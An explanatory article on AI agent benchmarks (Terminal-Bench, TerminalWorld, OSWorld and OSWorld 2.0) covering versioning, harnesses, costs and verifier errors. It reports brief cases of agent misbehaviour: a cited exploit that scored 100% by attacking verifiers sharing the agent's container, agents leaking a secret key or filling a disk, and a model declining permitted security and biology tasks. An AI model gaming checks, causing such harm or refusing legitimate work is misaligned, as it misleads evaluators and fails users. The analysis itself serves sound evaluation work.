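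Time limits cause a similar problem because a model's speed depends partly on how busy its provider's servers are. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5.5 took an average of 38 minutes per attempt on version 2.0 and 7 minutes on version 2.1, although most of the tasks were the same. A 30-minute limit would have cut off many of the attempts on version 2.0 but few on version 2.1.

For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team calibrated these allowances by running the tasks with far more of each resource than they seemed to need, then choosing settings that were still generous enough not to affect the scores. Every task now has a limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some attempts. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion and solved far more tasks.

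With a generous time limit, the score no longer reflects speed. An agent that repairs a server in 20 minutes gets the same credit as one that takes seven hours, though the difference would matter a great deal to a company whose website was down.

### Removing tasks and numbering versions

The team removed eight tasks from version 4.0. Two had public solutions, two prompted models to refuse on safety grounds, two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and two were saturated. The team counts a task as saturated only if every model in the latest generation, including the smaller ones, solves it in all five attempts.

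Removing a saturated task lowers scores slightly even though the agents haven't changed. An agent that solves 40 of 74 tasks scores 54.1%. If the team removes two tasks that every agent solves, its score falls to 38 of 72, or 52.8%. Removing these tasks saves evaluators money on runs that cannot distinguish one model from another.

Software developers often use three-part version numbers to warn users about changes that will break their programs. Terminal-Bench adopted the same idea with version 3.0, and its release post for version 4.0 gives the rules:

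- A change in the first number, as from 4.0.0 to 5.0.0, means that evaluators have to run the agents again. The team has changed something the agents encounter, such as the tasks, instructions, tools or time limits.
- A change in the second number means that evaluators can keep the agents' saved work and only grade it again, because the team has changed the tests.
- A change in the third number, for corrections to documentation and the like, means that old results still stand.

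According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Claude Opus 5.5's full run cost about $4,700, and grading saved files costs very little by comparison. Version 2.1 came before this numbering scheme. It changed some tasks' time and resource limits, which would now require a new first number.

### How a new version resets the scale

Six models have scores on the last three versions:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
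|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

Fable 5 scored 50 points lower on version 3.0 than on version 2.1 because the tasks became harder. A graph that joined the two versions would make progress in AI appear to collapse in July 2026. A forecaster cannot correct for this by adding a constant to every score, since Grok 4.5 dropped 61.5 points between the same versions.

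The new scale separates the models better. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0. Both models had solved most of the tasks in version 2.1, which left few where their results could differ.

The move from version 3.0 to 4.0 was smaller, but it also changed the scale. Fable 5's 33.8% on 74 tasks is equivalent to solving 25 of them. Even if it had failed all eight tasks that the team later removed, their removal would have raised its score only to 37.9% (25 of 66). Repairs, longer time limits, different settings or luck must account for the rest of its rise to 44.5%. Most other models' scores changed by only a few points, and Grok 4.5's larger drop coincided with a change of harness.

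### Reading the latest results

Claude Opus 5.5 is first on the 4.0 leaderboard that Snorkel AI reproduces, with 64.8%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 61.8%, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both have 58.2%, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 57.9%. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic has since reported 67.6% for Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November 2026. That is 1.2 points more than the 66.4% for Opus 5.5 in the same set of results.

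The benchmark has 66 tasks, so each is worth 1.5 points, and Opus 5.5's lead over Sonnet 5.5 amounts to two tasks. The leaderboard lists margins of about 3 points for run-to-run variation, so the order of these two models could easily change in new runs. The 20-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 is far too large for this variation to explain.

Costs vary more than scores. GPT-6.1 Sol's run cost about $600 and Fable 5.1's about $6,200, for practically the same result.

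The harness also affects the score. On the official leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex harness and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the successor to Terminus. Vals AI got a similar 76.4% in Terminus 2 but only 57.3% in Codex. Different settings, such as how much the model reasons before acting, might explain the lower Codex score. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5.5 spent about half as long on each attempt in Codex as in Terminus 2.

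Refusals also complicate the results. Some Terminal-Bench tasks involve computer security or biology, and Fable 5.1 often declines such work. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes a run on version 2.1 in which an older Claude model took over whenever this happened. Fable 5.1 scored 85.0% with this help and 79.0% when Vals AI counted the 23 assisted attempts, out of 267, as failures. The higher score is closer to what a customer with the same backup would get. The lower score is closer to what the model would achieve alone with its safeguards on, and neither score measures what it could do without them.

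A new benchmark can lose much of its headroom within months. Terminal-Bench-Science, an offshoot of Terminal-Bench with 70 tasks from scientists' own research, appeared in August 2026 with a best score of 30.0%. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 74.6% for the new model on the same version of the benchmark.

### TerminalWorld: tasks from recorded sessions

Experts who write tasks for a benchmark tend to look for hard problems, which may differ from what people usually do in a terminal. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TerminalWorld*, started instead from asciinema, a website where developers share recordings of their terminal sessions. The recordings are text, so a language model can read every command and its output. The researchers turned them into tasks in four steps:

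1. They collected 80,870 recordings and kept 9,492. They discarded those that exposed private data, contained destructive commands, used full-screen text editors or depended on things a container could not reproduce.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred what each developer had wanted and wrote an instruction describing only the end result. It also extracted a clean script from the recording to serve as the reference solution.
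3. An agent built a container for each task and ran the script in it, repairing the container until the script finished without an error. This worked for 5,035 tasks.
4. The agent wrote tests and tried them out. The complete solution had to pass every test, doing nothing had to fail every test, and a deliberately incomplete solution had to fail at least one. This left 1,530 tasks.

Testing incomplete solutions usefully supplements the oracle run, which cannot show that a test is too lenient. Three of the researchers also compared 150 of the finished tasks with the original recordings and judged 90.7% of them faithful.

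The resulting benchmark covers much more of what the command line offers. Its reference solutions use 1,280 different commands, 91% of which do not appear in Terminal-Bench 1.0 or 2.0. It is less certain whether the benchmark represents everyday work. The researchers note that most of the recordings are planned demonstrations, so they probably underrepresent the time developers spend debugging.

For their main experiment, the team checked 200 tasks by hand, favouring longer ones and those that need specialised tools. Eight models attempted them in Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 62.5%, and MiniMax M2.7 worst, with 49.0%. On average the models completed 87.5% of the tasks that involved setting up software but only 28.1% of those that involved making a program run faster.

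Opus 4.7 scored 62.5% in the Terminus 2 harness and 45.0% in another harness, OpenHands. Much of that gap came from evaluation software that crashed before the agent could start. Without those cases, the scores were 64.8% and 57.3%.

### Different commands, same result

Chu and colleagues also used the recordings to compare agents with people. For each solved task, they divided the number of commands that both the agent and the reference solution used by the number that either used. If the reference solution uses four commands, the agent uses six, and two are the same, the overlap is 2 ÷ 8 = 25%. The median overlap was 21.4%.

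In one task, the agent had to find a password in a file of recorded network traffic. The human used ettercap, while agents used tshark and Python. The verifier checked only the result, so it accepted both methods.

The figure probably exaggerates how differently agents and people work. The reference scripts leave out false starts and redundant commands, but the agents' records include every command they used to look around. An agent that listed some files, read two of them and then followed the human's method exactly would still have a low overlap.

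### What a correlation of 0.20 can show

Chu and colleagues also compared each model's TerminalWorld score with its published Terminal-Bench 2.0 score. The correlation was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. GPT-5.5 scored nearly 83% on Terminal-Bench but 53.5% on TerminalWorld, where it ranked sixth of the eight models. They concluded that Terminal-Bench scores only weakly predict performance on real terminal work.

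Eight models are too few to establish this. A standard way to find the uncertainty in a correlation $r$ among $n$ models is to transform it so that its error is roughly normal, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and transform back:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With $r = 0.20$ and $n = 8$, the 95% interval runs from −0.59 to 0.79, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

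The published Terminal-Bench scores also came from a mixture of harnesses, while the TerminalWorld scores all came from Terminus 2. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which scored 73.2% rather than 83% when Vals AI ran version 2.0 in Terminus 2. Six of the eight models also appear in Vals AI's Terminus 2 results for version 2.1, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Model | TerminalWorld | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
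|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.5% | 68.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57.5% | 53.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.5% | 76.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 49.0% | 48.7% |

The correlation in this table is 0.30, but it rises to 0.60 without GPT-5.5 and falls to −0.29 without MiniMax M2.7. Because removing one model changes it this much, the correlation is weak evidence of how the two benchmarks relate in general.

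The choice of models also lowers the correlation. All eight were strong, and their TerminalWorld scores fell within 13.5 points of one another. On 200 tasks, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could account for a good part of the differences. Adding a hypothetical weak model that scored 10% on both benchmarks would raise the correlation in the table from 0.30 to 0.90. Terminal-Bench scores could therefore separate weak models from strong ones but still be a poor guide to how the strong ones rank on a different kind of work.

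The attempts themselves provide better evidence that the two benchmarks test somewhat different skills. In 55.3% of the failed attempts on TerminalWorld, the agent never used a specialised tool that the reference solution relied on. One agent, asked to produce a DjVu document, spent 56 turns trying to assemble the file by hand, although two programs for the job were already on the machine. Terminal-Bench rarely requires such tools, so a developer could improve a model's score there without fixing this weakness.

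Testing a few dozen models of widely varying strength on both benchmarks, in the same harness, would give a much more reliable correlation. A company choosing between two leading models for its servers would still learn more from trying both on a sample of its own tasks.

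## Building and running a desktop benchmark

A desktop is harder to keep constant than a container with a shell because programs take time to open and websites change from month to month. OSWorld, the desktop benchmark used in several earlier examples, shows how evaluators deal with this. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released it with several partners in April 2024. The group released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025 and a much harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026.

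### The 2024 original

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* has 369 tasks on Ubuntu and another 43 on Windows for extra analysis. Each task has a configuration file that specifies how to prepare the virtual machine, what to do once the agent stops, which files to collect and which function grades them.

A task can start partway through a job, as real requests often do. In one task, the user wants a picture inserted at the cursor, so the setup has to open a document and move the cursor to the ninth line before the agent takes its first screenshot.

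Desktop tasks vary so much that grading them requires a lot of code. OSWorld uses 134 grading functions. WebArena, an earlier benchmark that tests agents on reproducible versions of everyday websites, uses only five grading functions for its 812 tasks. Its designers generated those tasks from 241 templates. AndroidWorld, from 2024, tests agents on Android phones and varies the details of its tasks from run to run.

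People completed 72.36% of OSWorld's 369 tasks, while the best model completed 12.24%. Models struggled mainly with grounding and with knowing how the programs worked.

Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to start properly, so XLANG Lab lets evaluators leave them out. An agent that solves 300 of the other tasks scores 83.1% without those eight and 81.3% if they count as failures.

### The repair of July 2025

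XLANG Lab had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before their release. Over the next fifteen months it still received about 300 complaints, many of them from AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months dealing with them.

Many of the faults came from the live web. Some sites had begun to block automated visitors or ask them to prove they were human. Speedtest.net had removed the export button that one task relied on. Booking tasks stopped working as their dates passed.

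Other faults came from timing. In the picture task, the setup pressed the down key eight times to move the cursor to line nine. If the word processor was still loading, the key presses might have no effect, leaving the cursor at the top. An agent that then put the picture where the user had asked would fail, because the grader expected it on line nine.

The remaining faults were in the instructions and graders. One task asked for a purple background without specifying the shade. Another asked the agent to double the line spacing of a document's first two paragraphs, which were separated by an empty line. The grader should accept the result whether or not the agent also changed the spacing of that empty line. The designers had also marked some tasks as impossible, expecting the agent to recognise this, but agents found ways to complete them. One agent changed the background of VS Code by installing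 an extension, a method nobody had considered.

XLANG Lab changed the graders rather than the tasks where it could, to keep old and new scores as similar as possible. The revised graders accepted several correct answers, small differences in colour and equivalent spreadsheet formulas. The team also moved some tasks to less protected websites and made the setup wait until a program had opened.

OSWorld-Verified did not include a new human baseline. Its announcement compared agents' scores on the repaired tasks with the 72% human score from 2024. Faulty tasks had probably lowered that score too, so a fair human baseline for OSWorld-Verified might be somewhat higher.

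### Running hundreds of desktops

At first, evaluators ran OSWorld's virtual machines on their own computers. A full run took more than ten hours, and the computer's speed could affect the score. XLANG Lab moved the benchmark to Amazon's cloud service, where up to 50 machines can run at once. If each of 361 tasks takes five minutes, running them one at a time takes 30 hours, while 50 machines finish in about 40 minutes.

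After the move, the office program LibreOffice could take a full minute to open on a newly started cloud machine, so the team had to shrink the stored template and adjust the disk settings.

Scores had also become hard to compare because laboratories kept their own repaired copies of the tasks, and some had altered tasks in ways that raised their results. Developers can now submit their agent's code to XLANG Lab for official verification, and the lab runs it and publishes the result. Institutions the lab trusts can submit their records instead.

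### Best scores from 2024 to 2026

XLANG Lab divides agents into three types. General models can do many things besides operating a computer, specialised models are trained only for that, and agentic frameworks combine one or more models in a fixed workflow. In a common arrangement, one model plans and another finds the right place on the screen.

The framework a model runs in can more than double its score. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks on its own and 56.0% inside a framework called Agent S2.5, with a limit of 100 steps in both cases.

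The table below therefore separates bare models, whether general or specialised, from larger systems. From July 2025 on, it uses the official results that Yutori reproduces, except for GPT-5.4. That score comes from Future Humanism (2026), which reported it when OpenAI released the model.

| Date | Agent | Type | Version | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original study | Bare model | Original | 12.2% |
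| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Bare model | Verified | 43.9% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | Larger system | Verified | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | Larger system | Verified | 69.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bare model | Verified | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Larger system | Verified | 72.6% |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | Larger system | Verified | 74.5% |
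| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Bare model | Verified | 75.0% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | Bare model | Verified | 80.4% |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Larger system | Verified | 83.6% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Larger system | Verified | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Bare model | Verified | 86.0% |

The list Yutori reproduces ends in early August 2026. By then, developers were turning to the harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. The computer-use results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement include OSWorld 2.0 but not OSWorld-Verified.

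### Who passed the human baseline first

GPT-5.4's score of 75.0% on March 5, 2026 was the first widely reported score above the human baseline, but two larger systems had already passed that baseline. The HIPPO Agent had scored 74.5% eight days earlier, and Agent S3 72.6% in December 2025.

Agent S3 outscored the human testers by 0.24 points, less than a single task. It made ten attempts at each task and chose the one it judged best, an advantage the testers did not have. With one attempt per task, it averaged 66.0% using Claude Opus 4.5.

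Future Humanism made a narrower claim for GPT-5.4, calling it the first general-purpose model above human level. Even this claim is uncertain because LLM Stats' *OSWorld* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 72.7%, also just above the baseline, without giving a date. GPT-5.4 was clearly ahead of the baseline, by about ten tasks, and did not need a framework. For forecasting what ordinary users will have, that matters more than which agent came first.

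### Reading an OSWorld-Verified score

The official results include the step limit, which has a large effect on scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

They also give a standard deviation, which is 0.0 for most agents because XLANG Lab ran those agents only once. Holo3, which had two runs, has a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

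Developers' own scores can differ from the official ones. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% in June, close to the official 86.0%. But The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 78.4%, while its official score is 72.1%. A forecaster who mixed developers' scores with official ones could mistake a gap of about six points between evaluators for progress.

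### Collecting 108 longer workflows

By mid-2026 the best models were completing over 80% of OSWorld's tasks, which take people a median of about two minutes. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and about 70% take a skilled person more than an hour. The tasks include editing video, drawing machine parts and applying for visas, and three-quarters can involve more than one application or website.

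Companies seldom publish their working procedures, so the team had to find realistic work elsewhere. It tried four methods:

- Trained annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks. They learned a subject from tutorials and manuals, looked for real jobs in Reddit discussions and in their own work, and wrote the task, its files and its grader. A second annotator checked each proposal.
- Interviews with people who do the work produced good ideas but took too much effort to conduct in large numbers.
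- Questionnaires were quick to send out but led to few usable tasks, because respondents misjudged the difficulty and seldom supplied missing details.
- Language models proposed many tasks, but often with unrealistic files or unrelated steps strung together.

The tasks therefore mostly reflect what well-prepared outsiders believe professional work involves. Research, education and creative production also make up over 40% of them. A high score would be better evidence of an agent's ability to do long computer tasks in general than of its ability to do the work of any one occupation.

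Each task then went through three checks. A coding agent wrote tests for the grader, two people did the whole task, and several leading agents attempted it. The team looked for correct work that the grader would reject and for ways to earn credit without completing the task. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route would pass.

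### Websites that stay the same

The team built its own websites to avoid the problems that live ones had caused. *OSWorld 2.0* reports 31 of them, although its appendix names 48. MailHub stands in for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack and ExpenseFlow for Oracle's expense software. Agents can still use the open internet, and the invented names keep them from ending up in the real Gmail after closing a tab.

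Before a run, the setup loads a file that describes the website's starting state, such as the messages in an inbox or the payments in a bank account. The agent uses the site through a browser, as a person would. When the agent stops, the grader reads the site's new state and any files the agent uploaded. Several agents can use one site at the same time because the site stores each agent's data separately.

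The team also made the starting files consistent with one another. If the inbox contains a hotel receipt, the bank account should show the matching payment, unless the task is meant to contain a discrepancy.

### Messages that arrive mid-task

In ten of the tasks, the setup sends new emails or chat messages while the agent is working. In one task, the agent fills in a purchase order under rules that a manager has posted in TeamChat. During the run, the manager allows an exception for one item, then raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the channel only at the start will fill in the form according to the old rules.

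In six other tasks, content on the screen keeps moving. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up advertisement drifts around the page, so when the agent tries to close it, it tends to click where the advertisement used to be.

### A simulated user

Some tasks can't be completed correctly unless the agent asks a question. In one, the agent has to fill out a US exchange visa application that requires proof of $18,000 in funds, but the certificate on file shows only $12,000. The agent should stop and ask instead of submitting an application that will probably fail.

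Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays a simulated user who answers such questions. It uses only the facts that the task's designers gave it, so it cannot do the agent's work or invent a convenient document. It answers only when asked, so it does not warn an agent that guesses.

### About 27 checkpoints per task

Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints, which the grader applies to the final state of the computer. Most checkpoints are ordinary programs that check a value or a file. Language models judge the rest by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email suits its context. The checkpoints judged by models account for 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task.

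Epoch AI notes that the checkpoints carry different weights. An agent can therefore earn a partial score of 50% by passing a few important checkpoints or many minor ones.

Some tasks have separate checks for harm that the score would miss. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site but published a secret access key with it. Another noticed that the machine had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, filling the disk. These findings go into a safety report and do not lower the agent's score.

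### A reimbursement claim, step by step

The instruction for one of the tasks, as Steel.dev quotes it, is "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." It doesn't say which trip, how much money or what the company allows. The agent has to find all of this on the computer:

1. A PDF guide is already open. The agent reads it to learn which account code belongs to each kind of expense and which documents it must upload.
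2. In the inbox, it finds receipts and electronic tickets. It works out the right amounts and compares them with the travel charges in the bank account.
3. The form asks for employee details that neither the instruction nor the guide contains. The agent can recover them from an earlier report in ExpenseFlow.
4. It enters the expenses in the portal, which imitates dated office software, and attaches the documents.
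5. A new email arrives and changes what the claim should contain. The agent has to notice it and correct any entries that are now wrong.
6. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and nothing on the computer settles the matter, so the agent asks the user.
7. It reviews the whole claim and submits it.

Each of these steps would be an ordinary OSWorld task on its own, but together they are difficult because they depend on one another. If the agent takes a wrong amount from a receipt in step 2, it can do everything else correctly and still submit a wrong claim.

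If the task had 27 checkpoints of equal weight, an agent that got one account code wrong and forgot one attachment would fail the task but earn a partial score of 25 ÷ 27, or 93%.

### First results and costs

XLANG Lab tested seven models with screenshots and a limit of 500 steps. The table shows five of them at their highest reasoning settings. The last column shows the cost per completed task, which is the cost per task divided by the success rate.

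| Agent | Success rate | Partial score | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

Opus 4.8 completed about 22 of this benchmark's 108 tasks, although it had scored over 83% on OSWorld-Verified. Success rates were even lower on the longest tasks.

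MiniMax M3's low cost in the last column doesn't include the cost of checking its work. Someone would have to examine about 22 attempts to find one that the model had completed, and for tasks of this length that could take longer than doing the job themselves.

Opus 4.8's extra cost is hard to justify on these numbers. It cost $38.80 more per task than Opus 4.7 and its success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher, so each additional completed task cost about $1,600. That gain might be due to chance, since a success rate near 20% on 108 tasks has a standard error of almost 4 points. Opus 4.8's 7.6-point lead over GPT-5.5 is also only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, assuming the two results are independent.

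The first three agents in the table could request several actions per step, so they could take more actions within the same step limit. Opus 4.8 averaged 482 actions per task in 103 steps. When it had to request actions one at a time, it completed 18.5% of the tasks instead of 20.6%.

Lower step limits hurt some agents far more than others. According to the *OSWorld 2.0* page of Snorkel AI, which supported the project, GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, requesting one action at a time, rose from 4.6% to 13.0% and then 13.9%. GPT-5.5 therefore scored almost three times as high as Opus 4.7 at 150 steps, but slightly lower at 500.

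### What 62.6% and 73% measured

*AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, August 2026) reported that Sai, an agent from the company Simular, had a 73% success rate on the benchmark's tasks, compared with 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.57% for Claude Opus 5. Cross concluded that Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of such tasks without human help.

All three figures are partial scores. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists Sai with a partial score of 73.0% and a success rate of 28.25%. Sai therefore left 71.75% of the tasks unfinished, while Cross assumed it left 27%. It earned an average of about 62% of the credit on those tasks ((73.0 − 28.25) ÷ 71.75).

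Sai's result is still impressive for its price. Simular reports a cost of $15.70 per attempted task, which works out to about $56 per completed task, less than a sixth of what Opus 4.8 had cost two months earlier.

### The latest results

XLANG Lab published the original tasks in release 2026.06.24, and release 2026.08.08 changed some of the tasks and grading. OpenAI and Google have also reported scores on an offline subset, which contains only the tasks that work without internet access. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), as of early September, XLANG Lab had not updated the official leaderboard since June 25. Most newer figures therefore come from the developers or from Snorkel AI.

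| Agent | Partial score | Success rate | Source of the figures | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic | August release, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5, first entry | 77.7% | 44.3% | Snorkel AI | Release not stated |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular | Release not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | OpenAI | August release, offline subset |
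| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not given | Google | August release, offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI | Release not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta | August release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI | Release not stated |

The highest success rate is 44.3%, for Claude Opus 5, but Snorkel AI's leaderboard has a second entry for the model that is 13 points lower, with the same reasoning effort and ability to batch actions. Different releases of the tasks might explain the gap, though Snorkel AI does not say so on the leaderboard. Anthropic's 41.7% for Fable 5.1 comes from a run with modified tasks and grading, and OpenAI left that version out of its own comparison for this reason.

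Even the lower figure for Opus 5 is well above the 20.6% that Opus 4.8 scored in June. The best agents now probably complete between 30% and 45% of tasks.

Models are also getting faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on the offline subset, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol has a partial score of 65.7% on the same tasks.

The choice of measure can change the order of the agents. Sai has a higher partial score than the second entry for Opus 5 but a lower success rate. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it separates them better, whereas Epoch AI's chart uses the success rate. Comparing GPT-5.5's score from Epoch AI with GPT-6 Astra's from Steel.dev would therefore show a jump from a 13.0% success rate to a 72.6% partial score. GPT-5.5's partial score is 49.5%, though it comes from a different set of tasks than GPT-6 Astra's.

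## Checking whether a score can be trusted

Comparing two scores can be misleading even when both use the same measure and the same release of a benchmark. One agent may have avoided the skill the benchmark is supposed to test, the verifier may have rejected good work, or the harness may have done much of the job. Evaluators should check the tasks first, because later checks can't make up for tasks that test the wrong skill.

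### Tasks that hardly need the screen

Epoch AI audited OSWorld task by task. One researcher classified all 361 tasks that don't involve Google Drive, and a second reviewed a random sample. The published percentages reflect how often the two agreed:

- About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In one, the user wants to force a frozen word processor to quit from the command line.
- A further 30% normally involve the graphical interface, but an agent can replace much of the clicking with shell commands and Python scripts.
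- About 10% have serious errors.
- About 10% rely on live data from the internet.

An agent could therefore do well on 45% of the benchmark with little skill at using a screen. Suppose Agent A solves 95% of those tasks and 50% of the rest, while Agent B solves 70% of each group. Both score about 70% overall, but separate scores for the two groups would show that B is 20 points better on the tasks that need the mouse.

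OSWorld also tests how well an agent guesses what the user meant. One task asks the agent to align a text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was too unclear to be fair. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by rewriting OSWorld's instructions to spell out what counts as success. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.2% to 73.1%.

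The criteria came from the grading code, so part of the gain may come from revealing demands that no user would expect. For example, one task asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but its verifier also requires pick-up and drop-off to be at noon.

Tasks on live websites can change in difficulty without anyone editing them. One such task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. Its verifier checks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter rule than Epoch AI. Three reviewers independently judged whether each of OSWorld's 369 tasks required the agent to use a live public service, and only the 295 tasks that all three accepted were kept, which excluded 20% of the benchmark.

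### Wrong verdicts on failed runs

Some of the errors Epoch AI found are simple. In one task, the stored answer to a price calculation is 24.93, while the researchers got 25.27. Reading the tasks can uncover such errors, but it doesn't show how often they change a result.

Checking whether a score can be trusted requires someone to look at what the agents did. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models separately reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning from every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models disagreed.

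| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Verifier errors | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

The audit found that in 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the verifier rejected the work. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, was a question about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, a set of questions about the open web, agents had to use search engines that required proof they were human. The audit found no wrong verdicts on WorkArena, which checks the records and fields in a business program.

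The overall figure of 15.3% has a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%, and the samples for individual benchmarks are too small to rank them. The figure also depends on who reviews the runs. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers saw, the share of verdicts each reviewer considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, one model found 8 verifier errors instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

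Suppose an agent scores 70% on a benchmark with 100 tasks. If 10.7% of its 30 failures are verifier errors, it completed about three more tasks than it was credited with, and its true success rate is about 73%. Another 4.7% of the failures, or about 1.4, come from broken tasks, and removing those tasks would raise the rate to about 74%.

This correction can't simply be reused for a better agent. The wrong verdicts in the example cover about 4.6 tasks in total. If a later agent scores 90% but still fails those same tasks, they make up almost half of its ten failures. Checking each remaining failure therefore becomes more important as scores approach 100%.

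### False passes

Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit can't show how often verifiers pass bad work. At least one verifier in OSWorld would pass bad work. In its task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet displayed at 260% are too big to click. The verifier checks only that the agent has zoomed out, so it would accept an unreadable 10% zoom.

False passes can cancel or outweigh the correction for false failures. In the example above, the verifier marked 3.2 successes as failures. If 4.6% of the 70 passes were false, that would remove 3.2 successes and leave the true rate at 70%. With a higher share of false passes, the published score would be too high.

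Some evidence suggests that the share can be much higher. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that human annotators had labelled as successes in AgentRewardBench, a collection of labelled web runs, and rejected 8 of them. In one, the agent had to find a product whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop computer, but it chose one with a screenshot of a phone. With only 30 runs, the true share of wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The labels also came from people, so the result doesn't give an error rate for programmed verifiers.

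Deliberate cheating can distort scores far more. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on Terminal-Bench and two coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. It targeted verifiers that ran in the same container as the agent. Terminal-Bench abandoned this arrangement in version 3.0.

Like the TerminalWorld team, Zhang and colleagues tested verifiers with empty and incomplete work. They also corrupted one file in an otherwise correct result. This test is particularly useful because an agent that nearly finishes a task is more likely to pass by mistake than one that does nothing. Another test removes one check from a verifier to see whether any of the sample work exposes the gap. If none does, the samples are too similar to test the verifier properly.

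### What went wrong in the genuine failures

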